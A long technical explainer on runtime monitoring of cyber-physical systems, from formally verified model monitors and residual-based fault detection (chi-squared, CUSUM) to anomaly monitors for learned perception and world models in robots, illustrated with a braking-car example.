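For an actuator, the monitor checks whether some disturbance within the bound explains the measurement. If the controller commands braking at 8 m/s² and the brakes may deliver up to 0.5 m/s² more or less, the monitor accepts any drop in speed between 0.75 and 0.85 m/s over 0.1 s. The safety proof has to hold for every disturbance within the bound, so it must assume the weakest braking, 7.5 m/s², which raises the stopping distance from 25 m to about 26.7 m. Because the proof covers every possible value, the monitor doesn't need to identify which one occurred.

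For a sensor, the monitor checks whether the model allows a change from some true value within Δ of the last reading to some true value within Δ of the new one. The two readings may be wrong in opposite directions, so the check has to tolerate a difference of 2Δ between the measured change and the true change. For the car, 0.1 s of full braking lowers the true speed by 0.8 m/s on a dry road and 0.4 m/s on the wet one.

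| Speed sensor's error bound | Measured drops the monitor accepts | Measured drops possible on the wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.6 to 1.0 m/s | 0.2 to 0.6 m/s |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.4 to 1.2 m/s | 0 to 0.8 m/s |

With the better sensor, the monitor detects the wet road after one sample in all but the most extreme case, but with the worse sensor it may not.

A check on pairs of readings can also miss a slow drift. Each check starts from the latest reading, so small errors can add up without any single step looking impossible. Mitsch and Platzer prove that after n steps the true value may be up to 2Δ(n + 1) away from where the model puts it. In their example, an aircraft measures the speed of an intruder, which the model assumes to be constant. The true speed starts at 0.5, and the sensor's error is at most 0.1. After ten steps, the bound on undetected drift is 2.2, more than four times the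 initial speed.

They fix this by keeping a running range of possible true values. Suppose the sensor reads 0.45, then 0.58, then 0.66. The first reading means that the true speed is between 0.35 and 0.55. The second allows 0.48 to 0.68, so the range that fits both is 0.48 to 0.55. The third requires at least 0.56, so no constant speed fits all three. The monitor with a history raises an alarm, but the check on pairs would have accepted both steps because consecutive readings differ by no more than 0.2.

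Mitsch and Platzer tested the monitors in simulations with random actuator disturbances, using 100 runs of 50 steps for most cases. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error, 94% of the steps that the monitor for a water tank accepted actually complied with the model, and it accepted 93% of all compliant steps. For a train controller, the figures were 100% and 98%.

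Sensor error also makes the formulas longer. The water-tank monitor has 100 arithmetic and logical operations, while the monitor for a robot that avoids moving obstacles has 10,980. The software took about half an hour to derive the robot's formula, but it does this before deployment, so the robot only has to evaluate the result.

All of these guarantees depend on a firm bound on the sensor's error. A faulty sensor breaks that assumption, so Mitsch and Platzer rely on a separate system that combines several sensors to remove outliers. When no firm bound is available, engineers use residual checks with statistical thresholds. Unmeasured variables are even harder to check, because the monitor can only infer them from their effects on other variables.

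### From formula to machine code

The formulas from ModelPlex use real numbers with unlimited precision, which no processor can store. A rounding error could turn a failed check into a passed one, and a programmer could make a mistake when translating a formula by hand. VeriPhy addresses both problems with an automated chain of tools that turns a verified model into machine code, with a proof that each step preserves safety.

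VeriPhy stores each quantity as an interval between two machine numbers that is guaranteed to contain the true value. Suppose the corridor robot may drive only if d is at least 0.1 m, and the interval for d runs from 0.0999 to 0.1001 m. The program can't determine whether the condition is true, so it uses the fallback, which is always allowed because the model lets the robot stop at any time. A verified compiler then produces code for common processors, and Bohrer and colleagues ran the result on an off-the-shelf robot.

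This approach still requires trusting some software, including the core code of two other theorem provers (about 12,000 lines), a hand-written parser and the software that solves the arithmetic. The untrusted controller must also be unable to overwrite the monitor's memory.

In VeriPhy, the program engages the verified fallback after a bad command but signals an error after a failed model check. In the formal version of the program, the model check is a test that ends the run if it fails, and a box covers only runs that pass their tests. The safety theorem therefore covers the machine only up to the last sample that passed the model check.

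According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the researchers later rebuilt the approach on a different mathematical foundation, constructive hybrid games, to make it more robust and able to support more kinds of model.

### Several candidate models

When a model monitor rejects the only model, the system has detected that the model is wrong but has no replacement. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives the system several models from the start, each with its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. The controller learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

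In each cycle, the algorithm removes every model whose monitor rejects the latest measurement. It then works out which actions are safe under all remaining models, and the learning controller chooses one of them. At first the system has to satisfy the most cautious model on every point, but it gains freedom as observations eliminate models.

Designers create the candidates by changing an existing model and its proof together. For example, they can insert a measured value for an unknown parameter, add a disturbance, or replace a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle. Another procedure learns simple equations of motion from recorded data, then constructs a controller and a safety proof for those equations.

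Suppose the braking car has two models, one for a dry road (braking at 8 m/s²) and one for a wet road (4 m/s²). Its stopping distance from 20 m/s on the wet road is 50 m. While both models remain possible, the car may hold that speed for another 0.1 s only if at least 50 m will remain afterwards, so it has to start braking by the time the gap is 50 m.

To find out which model is right, the car has to do something for which the two predict different measurements. They predict the same measurements at constant speed, so at 60 m the car brakes fully for 0.1 s, which is safe according to both models. The table assumes exact sensors and adds an icy road, which neither model describes.

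| Road | Speed after the test | Surviving model | Gap after the test | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 8 m/s² | 19.2 m/s | Dry | 58 m | 23 m |
| Wet, 4 m/s² | 19.6 m/s | Wet | 58 m | 48 m |
| Icy, 2 m/s² | 19.8 m/s | None | 58 m | 98 m |

On the dry road, the car can now hold its speed for about another 35 m, compared with about 12 m if the wet model had not been ruled out. On the wet road, it can hold its speed for about another 10 m. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version of the algorithm that seeks out such tests. If, for every wrong model and every state, some action is safe according to all the models and can expose the wrong one, the true model will eventually be the only one left, with probability 1.

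The safety theorem for this method has two main conditions. The set must contain an accurate model, and every state must have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining models. The accurate model never fails its own monitor, so it stays in the set and can rule out any unsafe action.

The icy road violates the condition that the set contains an accurate model, and no model survives the test. Fulton and Platzer's published algorithm allows an action if it is safe under every surviving model. When no models survive, every action meets this condition, including full acceleration towards the obstacle. The theorem's assumptions exclude this case, so it isn't an error in the proof. But anyone who builds such a system has to add a rule that an empty set triggers the fallback. On the ice, even that would come too late, because the car needs 98 m to stop and has 58 m.

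A false model that remains in the set is more dangerous than an empty set because it triggers no alarm. With a speed sensor that may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the wet model is consistent with a measured drop of 0.2 to 0.6 m/s during the braking test. On ice the true drop is 0.2 m/s, so the measurement could easily fall within that range. The car would then eliminate the dry model, keep the wet one and rely on a stopping distance of about 48 m.

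A change in the road surface causes a similar problem. Suppose the car tests its brakes on a dry stretch and eliminates the wet model, but the last 30 m before the obstacle are wet. It follows the dry model and doesn't brake until it is about 25 m away, which is far too late. When the next measurement contradicts the dry model, the car can't return to the wet one, because the basic algorithm never restores a model it has removed. Fulton and Platzer describe a variant that restores the full set when the system moves to a new task, such as from a junction to a pedestrian crossing. It would help here only if the car received a signal that the road surface had changed.

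A single sensor error can also make the algorithm permanently discard the true model, if the error exceeds the tolerance in that model's monitor. A wider tolerance makes this less likely but lets false models survive longer.

There may also be no action that is safe under all the candidate models. For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, full braking is always safe under both models. But if one model predicts that a pedestrian will step to the left and another that she will step to the right, each may rule out the manoeuvre that the other requires. The more candidates the designers add to make sure that the true model is among them, the more likely such a deadlock becomes.

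Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the vehicle in front. An unknown factor, random but constant within each training episode, changed the effect of each acceleration command. Over 1,000 episodes, the new method had no crashes, while an earlier method that used a single model had 204. The new method also earned more reward. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions are true. The experiment did not test what happens when the true factor is missing from the set or changes partway through an episode.

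### HYDRA: a proposed library of local models

Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) address the case in which no model fits. In *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, they argue that safety evidence for learned models should rest on many small models, each valid in a stated range of conditions. They object to relying on one large model that engineers keep retraining, because an update for icy roads may change its predictions for dry ones and so invalidate earlier tests.

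HYDRA has a library of specialist models whose parameters stay fixed once engineers have validated them. A component called the Governor weights each specialist by how well it fits recent observations, then selects one or blends their predictions. A separate coverage-gap monitor checks whether the library as a whole still describes what is happening. It uses the size of the prediction errors, the uncertainty in the Governor's weights, and how long the problem lasts. If the monitor rejects the whole library, a Simplex switch can hand control to the fallback.

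HYDRA therefore responds explicitly to an empty set, which the off-model algorithm does not. But its blending is less cautious than requiring all the models to agree. Suppose the Governor gives a dry-road specialist a weight of 0.9 and a wet-road specialist 0.1. The blended deceleration is 7.6 m/s², which implies a stopping distance of about 26 m, but the car needs 50 m if the road is wet. Spotorno and colleagues recommend blending only where the mixture makes physical sense and all the specialists' outputs meet a common safety condition. They recommend switching from one specialist to another when conditions are clearly different.

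A system can become unstable by switching between controllers that are each stable alone. A standard result sets a minimum average time between switches of ln(μ)/α, where α is the rate at which an energy-like quantity decays under each controller and μ is the largest factor by which that quantity can grow at a switch. If the quantity can double at each switch and decays at a rate of 0.5 per second, the average time between switches must be more than about 1.4 s. A car driving over alternating wet and dry patches may have to switch more often than that.

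HYDRA is so far only a proposal. Spotorno and colleagues report no experiments, and they describe their example, a car that drives from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch, as a hypothesis. They say a fair test should include noisy sensors, tyres the system has never encountered, friction that changes gradually or differs between the left and right wheels, and faults that look like a change of road. It should compare HYDRA with a single fixed model, a model that adapts during operation, and established methods that combine several models, each with the same kind of fallback.

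The researchers would measure how often each system breaks a safety limit, how well it brakes, how quickly it detects that its models no longer fit, and how often it intervenes unnecessarily. They would also measure how much of the time the fallback is in control, because a monitor that rejected the library too readily could keep the car safe but leave it hardly able to drive.

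## Residual checks: comparing predictions with measurements

Model monitors need a firm bound on sensor error, but many sensors have none because their errors are usually small but occasionally large. A residual check instead treats the difference between prediction and measurement as a random quantity, and raises an alarm when that difference is too unlikely. It will sometimes raise false alarms, and the designer has to choose how often. Engineers call this approach model-based fault detection.

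### How a filter produces the residual

The simplest residual check predicts each measurement from the one before. But the previous measurement contains noise, which carries over into the prediction. An observer reduces this noise by keeping a running estimate of the state, based on the model and all earlier measurements. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, write the model as

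xₖ₊₁ = Fxₖ + Guₖ + vₖ and yₖ = Cxₖ + ηₖ.

Here xₖ is the state at sample k, uₖ the command and yₖ the measurement. The matrices F and G describe how the state changes by itself and in response to the command, and C describes what the sensors measure. The terms vₖ and ηₖ are random noise in the physics and the sensors. The observer updates its estimate x̂ by the rule

x̂ₖ₊₁ = Fx̂ₖ + Guₖ + L(yₖ − Cx̂ₖ).

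The first two terms are the model's prediction. The bracket is the residual, rₖ = yₖ − Cx̂ₖ, and the gain L determines how strongly the residual corrects the estimate. A Kalman filter is an observer whose L minimizes the average squared estimation error. A larger L makes the estimate follow the sensor more closely, so less of any error appears in the residual.

For the braking car, suppose the speed sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.18 m/s, and random effects change the speed by a further 0.04 m/s or so between samples. The best gain is then about 0.2, and the residual has a standard deviation of about 0.2 m/s in normal operation. The table shows full braking from 20 m/s on the wet road, with noise left out for clarity. The model predicts that the speed will drop by 0.8 m/s per sample, but the speed drops by only 0.4 m/s.

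| Time | Measured speed | Predicted speed | Residual | Residual squared, in units of its normal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 19.6 m/s | 19.20 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 4.0 |
| 0.2 s | 19.2 m/s | 18.48 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 13.0 |
| 0.3 s | 18.8 m/s | 17.82 m/s | 0.98 m/s | 23.8 |
| 0.4 s | 18.4 m/s | 17.22 m/s | 1.18 m/s | 34.9 |

The residual grows because each prediction starts from an estimate that is already too low. If the car could brake for long enough, the residual would level off at 2 m/s, where the filter's correction (a fifth of the residual) cancels the model's error of 0.4 m/s per sample.

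### The chi-squared test

The last column of the table is the score z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the residual r in normal operation. With one sensor, z is r²/σ², where σ is the residual's standard deviation. With several sensors, Σ also accounts for differences in their noise and correlations between them. Designers compute Σ from the model as CPCᵀ + R₂, where P is the covariance of the filter's estimation error and R₂ is the covariance of the sensor noise.

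If the noise is Gaussian and the model is correct, z follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors. The designer chooses a false-alarm rate and sets the threshold to the value that z exceeds with that probability. For one sensor and one false alarm per thousand samples, the threshold is about 10.8, which corresponds to a residual of 3.3 standard deviations. On the wet road, z exceeds this threshold at the second sample.

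The probability that the test detects a fault depends on the size of the fault as well as the false-alarm rate. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), a survey, gives false-alarm rates of 4.6% for a threshold of two standard deviations and 0.3% for three. It lists the remaining 95.4% and 99.7% as detection probabilities, but these are the shares of normal samples that raise no alarm. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a fault that shifts the residual by one standard deviation triggers an alarm on only about 2.3% of samples.

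### The cost of fewer false alarms

At ten samples per second, one false alarm per thousand samples means one every 100 seconds. If each false alarm engaged the fallback, the car would brake fully about 36 times an hour.

If the designers accept one false alarm per thousand hours, or one in 36 million samples, the threshold rises from 10.8 to about 30.9, which corresponds to a residual of 5.6 standard deviations. The wet-road residual still exceeds this by the fourth sample. Smaller mismatches are much harder to detect. If worn brakes slow the vehicle at 7.6 m/s² instead of 8, the residual settles at 0.2 m/s, a shift of one standard deviation, and the distance needed to stop from 20 m/s grows from 25 m to 26.3 m.

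A shift gives z a noncentral chi-squared distribution. *Wavelet-Packet-based Noise Signatures With Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Prediction* (2025) gives the general result that separation from normal operation depends on the squared size of the shift, measured in standard deviations. For one sensor, the average number of samples until an alarm is as follows.

| Lasting shift in the residual | One false alarm per 100 seconds | One false alarm per 1,000 hours |
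|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 91 samples (9 s) | About 380,000 samples (10.6 hours) |
| Three standard deviations | 2.6 samples (0.3 s) | About 190 samples (19 s) |

Even with the lower threshold, the test would usually miss the worn brakes, because the car stops in 2.6 seconds. The number of samples needed also varies widely. A test that needs 91 samples on average needs more than 200 one time in ten.

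Waiting for several threshold crossings in a row reduces false alarms. According to *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), requiring K consecutive crossings lowers the false-alarm rate from α to roughly α to the power K and adds at least K − 1 samples of delay. For one false alarm per thousand hours, a test that requires three crossings can use a threshold of about three standard deviations. It detects a shift of three standard deviations in about 13 samples, compared with 190 for a single-crossing test, but still takes nearly two hours to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The calculation assumes that successive residuals are roughly independent, but a single disturbance that lasts for three samples can cause all three crossings.

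### Accumulating evidence

A test that checks each sample separately discards most of the evidence of a small, lasting shift. If every residual shifts by one standard deviation, the sum of 25 residuals shifts by 25 standard deviations, while the noise in the sum is only 5 times as large as in a single residual. The sum is therefore five of its own standard deviations from its normal value, although each residual looks ordinary.

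*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) uses the sum of the last ℓ values of z. In normal operation, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with ℓ times as many degrees of freedom, so the threshold is still easy to look up. With one sensor, a window of 20 samples and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the threshold is 45.3. Once the residual has been shifted by one standard deviation for the whole window, the sum exceeds that threshold about 29% of the time, while a single-sample test with the same false-alarm rate detects the shift 1.1% of the time.

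The cumulative-sum test, usually called CUSUM, doesn't need a fixed window. It starts with S = 0 and updates the sum at every sample:

S = max(0, S + z − b), with an alarm when S exceeds τ.

Here, b is a constant that the designer chooses, unrelated to the braking deceleration. With one sensor, z averages 1 in normal operation and 2 after a shift of one standard deviation. If b is 1.5, S tends to fall by 0.5 per sample in normal operation, and the maximum stops it from going below zero. After the shift, S tends to rise by 0.5 per sample until it reaches τ.

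Murguia and Ruths prove that S stays bounded in mean square during normal operation if b is larger than the number of sensors. With a smaller b, S would keep growing and cause false alarms however high τ was. Setting b just above the number of sensors makes the test sensitive to small changes. No exact formula gives τ for a chosen false-alarm rate, so Murguia and Ruths divide the range of S into small intervals, compute the probability of moving from each interval to the others, and calculate the average time until S passes τ. They then adjust τ until that time matches the chosen rate.

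The residual's sign is useful evidence when a fault pushes the residual steadily in one direction, but squaring discards it. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, describes a cumulative sum test that keeps separate sums for positive and negative deviations. At each sample, the test subtracts an allowance of half the shift that the designer wants to detect. The table compares the tests for a shift of one standard deviation, using standard approximations for the cumulative sums.

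| Test | Average delay with one false alarm per 100 seconds | Average delay with one false alarm per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 91 samples (9 s) | About 380,000 samples (10.6 hours) |
| Cumulative sum of z, with b = 1.5 | About 26 samples (2.6 s) | About 100 samples (10 s) |
| Cumulative sums that keep the sign | About 12 samples (1.2 s) | About 33 samples (3.3 s) |

Making false alarms 36,000 times rarer makes the single-sample test about 4,200 times slower but only roughly triples the delay of the signed sums. This is because a sum is exponentially less likely to reach a higher threshold in normal operation, so a modest increase in the threshold prevents most false alarms. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), which applies the method to quantum systems, cites Lorden's 1971 proof that CUSUM's delay is asymptotically optimal. When false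 alarms are very rare, no other test has a substantially shorter worst-case delay. The proof applies when designers know the distributions before and after the change, but in practice they have to guess the size of the shift.

Even the signed sums are too slow to detect the worn brakes if the car may have only one false alarm per thousand hours. They need about 3.3 seconds once the residual has settled, but the car stops in 2.6 seconds. Adding a metre or two to the stopping distance margin would protect the car better than any of these tests. Accumulating residuals helps less with large, sudden faults. If frequent false alarms are acceptable, the single-sample test and the signed sums both detect a shift of three standard deviations in about three samples.

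### Checks without a filter

A parity-space check combines several commands and measurements so that the unknown state cancels out. For the car under full braking, the combination y₂ − y₁ + 0.8 should be zero apart from noise, whatever the initial speed. On the wet road it is 0.4 m/s, about 1.6 times the noise in the combination. Longer measurement windows give a clearer signal.

Any fault that looks like a different initial state also cancels out. For example, if the speed sensor always reads 1 m/s too high, y₂ − y₁ is unchanged. *Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (2026) models this loss by dividing each fault into a visible part and a hidden part. In simulations with 4,000 fault-free trials per setting, the false-alarm rate stayed at its chosen value whatever the initial state. The test detected later faults more often, because more of each fault was visible, and its detection probability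 levelled off at 0.96.

Observers and parity checks are closely related because both compute residuals as weighted combinations of past commands and measurements. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) uses this relationship to build fault detectors from recorded data.

Set-based checks use firm bounds, such as Mitsch and Platzer's running range of possible speeds, instead of probabilities. They raise an alarm when no state fits all the measurements. They never raise a false alarm while the bounds hold, and they can guarantee detection of a large enough mismatch. If the speed sensor's error is at most 0.6 m/s and there is no other noise, the check is guaranteed to detect the wet road within seven samples, but it might not detect the worn brakes before the car stops.

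### When the threshold's assumptions fail

The actual false-alarm rate matches the one the designers chose only if the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and Σ is accurate. The monitor depends on these assumptions, and each can fail even when the machine is safe.

Linear models often approximate the dynamics around one operating point. For example, a car's air resistance grows with the square of its speed, so a linear model that fits at 20 m/s is wrong at 40 m/s. The residual then has a lasting shift even though the car has no fault.

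An error in Σ matters more when false alarms are meant to be rarer. If the residual's true standard deviation is 20% larger than the designers assumed, the time between false alarms falls from 100 seconds to about 16 with the threshold of 10.8, and from 1,000 hours to less than eight with the threshold of 30.9. If the designers overestimate the noise instead, real faults take longer to detect. Hashemi and Ruths (2019), in *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise*, point out that engineers often increase the noise covariance to cover imperfections in the model. This is cautious for control, but it makes the detector less sensitive.

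Non-Gaussian noise causes similar problems. In *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019) simulated a system with two sensors and a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. The threshold achieved this rate with Gaussian noise, but the rate was 29.81% with noise from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values. Those extreme values alone don't seem to explain so large an increase, because the rate would be only about 6% if the residual itself followed this distribution and had exactly the assumed covariance.

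Heavy tails increase the false-alarm rate by a much larger factor when the threshold is set for rare alarms. For one sensor whose residual follows the same t distribution, scaled to the correct variance, a threshold meant to give one false alarm every 100 seconds gives one about every 12 seconds, and a threshold meant to give one every thousand hours gives one about every two minutes.

One remedy is a threshold that keeps false alarms within the acceptable rate for any noise distribution with the given mean and covariance. Renganathan and colleagues derive it as p/A, where p is the number of sensors and A is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. For two sensors and a 5% rate, the threshold is 40, compared with about 6 under the Gaussian assumption. In simulation, the false-alarm rate was 0% with Gaussian noise and 0.83% with heavy-tailed noise. The guarantee holds, but for a single sensor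 checked ten times per second, allowing one false alarm per thousand hours gives a threshold of 36 million, which means a residual would have to reach 6,000 standard deviations to trigger an alarm.

Knowing more about the noise allows a lower threshold. *Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) uses the average of z and of its higher powers. The results below are from its example with two sensors, a 5% target and Gaussian noise.

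| What the designers know about z | Threshold | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The average of z | 40 | 0% |
| The averages of z and z² | 10.8 | 0.45% |
| The averages of the first four powers of z | 9.1 | 1% |
| The full distribution | 6.0 | 5% |

With heavier-tailed Laplacian noise, the first three thresholds were 39.8, 17.2 and 16.5, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 1%. The guarantee requires exact values for these averages. Estimates from data are uncertain, and averages of higher powers take more data to estimate because they depend heavily on rare, extreme values.

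Hashemi and Ruths approximate the noise distribution by a weighted sum of Gaussians. In their example, six Gaussians describe a sensor's irregular noise. For a threshold of 0.75, the method predicts a false-alarm rate of 47.8%, and a simulation gave 48.4%. The ordinary chi-squared formula would give about 39%. The example shows that the approximation is accurate in the middle of the distribution, but practical thresholds lie far out in the tail, because a useful detector can't raise an alarm on nearly half of all normal samples.

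Designers can also set the threshold directly from recorded residuals. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (2021) studies how reliable these thresholds are with limited data, and notes that the problem is harder for cumulative sums that reset after an alarm. Verifying a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data in any case. For example, a team would need about 3,000 hours of normal operation without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur at most once per thousand hours.

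Cumulative sum (CUSUM) tests are less sensitive to the shape of the noise than single-sample tests, because sums of many random values are closer to Gaussian than the individual values. SigmaXL, a statistics software company, simulated skewed, heavy-tailed data with thresholds meant to give one false alarm per 370 samples. CUSUM gave one per 161 samples, and a single-sample test gave one per 55.

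Cumulative sums are more sensitive than the single-sample test to small, lasting errors in the model, including harmless ones. Suppose the model slightly overestimates air resistance, which shifts the residual by 0.2 standard deviations while the car cruises but has almost no effect on safety. With thresholds meant to give one false alarm per thousand hours, the single-sample test would give one about every 590 hours, and the signed sums one about every five hours. A larger allowance would reduce these false alarms, but it would also hide small mismatches that matter.

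### Measured delays

Published detection delays range from fractions of a second to months, partly because some faults rarely affect the measurements. For example, a car that cruises for an hour without braking produces no evidence about its brakes. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) compares methods for finding faults in sensor networks in Oklahoma and Kenya. In one test on the Kenyan network, the best method had no false alarms but took about 53 days to detect faults. Another method had a false-alarm rate of about 15% in Kenya and took about 130 days to detect faults there, compared with about 51 days in Oklahoma, where rain was more frequent and less clustered.

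Missing data also delay detection. In the multi-robot study, a Kalman filter tracks each robot's progress. When messages stop arriving, the filter relies on predictions alone, and its uncertainty grows. After a certain time, the system stops declaring new faults because it can no longer distinguish a fault from an error in its estimate. This avoids false alarms, but gaps of tens of samples delayed detection substantially.

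### Finding the cause of an alarm

A large residual shows that the model and the measurements disagree, but either could be wrong. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) describes a vehicle's residual as a mixture of measurement noise and model errors, such as an unmodelled change in road friction. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) averages a Kalman filter's residuals over a sliding window and applies a chi-squared test to the average. A lasting shift in the residuals may come from an outside object disturbing the cable, an effect the model omits, or a changed parameter.

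In the braking car, the measured speed drops by 0.4 m/s per sample instead of 0.8. The road may be wet, the car may have lost half its braking force, or the brakes may be working properly while the speed sensor drifts upwards by 0.4 m/s per sample. All three produce the same readings, so no calculation on these readings alone can distinguish them.

Fault isolation is an attempt to identify the cause using several residuals that respond to different faults. Suppose the car also has a radar that measures how quickly the gap to the obstacle closes, and a sensor for brake pressure. The table shows which comparisons would raise an alarm, ignoring wheel slip.

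| Cause | Speed sensor and braking model | Radar and braking model | Speed sensor and radar | Brake pressure and command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road | Alarm | Alarm | Normal | Normal |
| Loss of brake pressure | Alarm | Alarm | Normal | Alarm |
| Drifting speed sensor | Alarm | Normal | Alarm | Normal |
| Drifting radar | Normal | Alarm | Alarm | Normal |
| Obstacle starts to roll | Normal | Alarm | Alarm | Normal |

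The pattern of alarms distinguishes the wet road from a brake fault and from a faulty speed sensor. A drifting radar and a rolling obstacle still produce the same pattern, so the car would need a camera or another independent measurement to tell them apart. The table also covers only single faults that the designers listed. If the road is wet and the speed sensor drifts, the first three comparisons may all raise an alarm, and that pattern matches no row.

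Testing each sensor's residual separately can also detect a fault sooner than testing one combined score. With ten sensors, the chi-squared threshold for one false alarm per thousand samples is about 29.6. If one sensor's residual shifts by three standard deviations, noise from the other nine partly hides the shift, and the combined test needs about 11 samples on average to detect it, compared with 2.6 for a test of that sensor alone. But running ten separate tests raises the overall chance of a false alarm, so each needs a somewhat higher threshold.

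Another approach compares the data with a model of each possible fault and chooses the one that fits best. The test in *Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* does this for every combination of starting time and input channel, so the best match estimates when the fault began and in which channel. *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels* (2025) uses a model of friction in the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. Its algorithm uses a few hours of measurements to determine whether the friction is normal and, if not, which anomaly is present. The researchers tested it on data from a detailed simulator built by Thales Alenia Space, a satellite manufacturer, without knowing the simulator's equations. This is a stronger test than using data generated by the detector's own model, although the data were still simulated.

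## Anomaly monitors for learned perception and learned world models

A residual check compares a measurement with a prediction from equations, but nobody can write equations that predict the next image from a car's camera. An image contains millions of numbers, which depend on the light, the weather and every object in view. Machines that rely on cameras therefore use learned components. A perception network turns an image into an estimate, such as the gap to an obstacle. A learned world model predicts what will happen next. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a world model doesn't have to produce realistic pictures, as long as it covers the parts of the world that matter for the task.

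An anomaly monitor for a learned perception model or world model learns what is normal from recordings. It gives each new input a numerical score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

### What a monitor can score

One kind of score is the distance from the training data. A network first converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar scenes have similar features. The monitor then measures how far the new image's features are from those of the training images. A common distance measure is the formula from the chi-squared test, rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is now the difference between the new image's features and their average in training.

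Another kind of monitor uses a network that has learned to reproduce its training data. An autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the monitor can use the reconstruction error as its anomaly score. A generative model learns the probability distribution of its training data, so the monitor can score an input by how unlikely it is under that distribution.

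An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Their answers tend to agree where the training data determines the answer. Three networks that estimate the distance to an obstacle at 29, 30 and 31 m disagree only slightly, but if they estimate 15, 30 and 48 m, at least two are badly wrong. The networks can also agree on a wrong answer.

A monitor can also score the prediction error of a learned world model. This is a residual check with a network in place of the equations. It can account for the robot's commands, so it can detect a gripper that fails to close when commanded, even if each image looks ordinary on its own.

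### From camera image to alarm

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built a monitor of this last kind, FoMo-FD, for surgical robots. The robot's controller is a neural network that imitates a human operator. FoMo-FD uses a world model trained only on successful demonstrations.

A pretrained network converts each camera image into features, and a second network compresses these to 2,048 numbers. The world model receives four successive compressed images and the four commands that follow them. It has learned what the compressed image after the last command usually looks like, given these inputs.

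The world model uses flow matching. During training, it learns to transform random Gaussian noise, in small steps, into the compressed image that actually came next. During operation, the monitor runs this transformation backwards from the image the camera has just recorded. A normal image turns back into ordinary noise, while an abnormal one tends to end up much further from zero. The score is the sum of the squares of the resulting 2,048 numbers.

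When the prediction is a Gaussian over a single number, the backward transformation subtracts the predicted mean from the observed value and divides by the predicted standard deviation. The score is then the squared residual divided by the predicted variance, as in the chi-squared test, which accounts for some steps of a task varying more than others. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

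| Event | Normal spread at this step | Deviation from the prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue folds in a normal way | 5 mm | 5 mm | 1 |
| Needle slips in the gripper | 0.5 mm | 3 mm | 36 |

A monitor that used only the deviation, or only the model's predicted uncertainty, would rate the harmless fold as more abnormal than the slip, because both are larger for the fold.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

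If the backward transformation worked perfectly, normal scores would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2,048 degrees of freedom, a mean of 2,048 and a standard deviation of 64. Because a learned transformation is only approximate, Huang and colleagues used conformal calibration, which takes the threshold from ranked scores instead of from the chi-squared distribution.

For each task, they ran the controller until it had succeeded 19 times, and they recorded the highest score in each successful run for calibration. With N runs and a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are sorted in ascending order. For 19 runs and a target of 5%, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores.

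A new successful run triggers a false alarm only if its highest score exceeds those of all 19 other runs. If the 20 runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

A new successful run therefore has at most a 5% chance of triggering any alarm, provided it is exchangeable with the calibration runs. This bound applies to each camera view separately. If an alarm from either of two cameras stops the robot, the bound rises to 10%.

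The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs the team might have collected. About one such set in seven gives a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 10%. With 99 runs, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score, and the chance of such a high rate falls to about one in 40. A 1% target requires at least 99 runs, and a 0.1% target requires at least 999.

The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the monitor catches, because it is calculated only from successful runs. A monitor that gave each run a single random score would also satisfy it, and would detect about 5% of failures. Agia (2026) points out in the doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that a guarantee on detection would require calibration on failed runs as well as successful ones.

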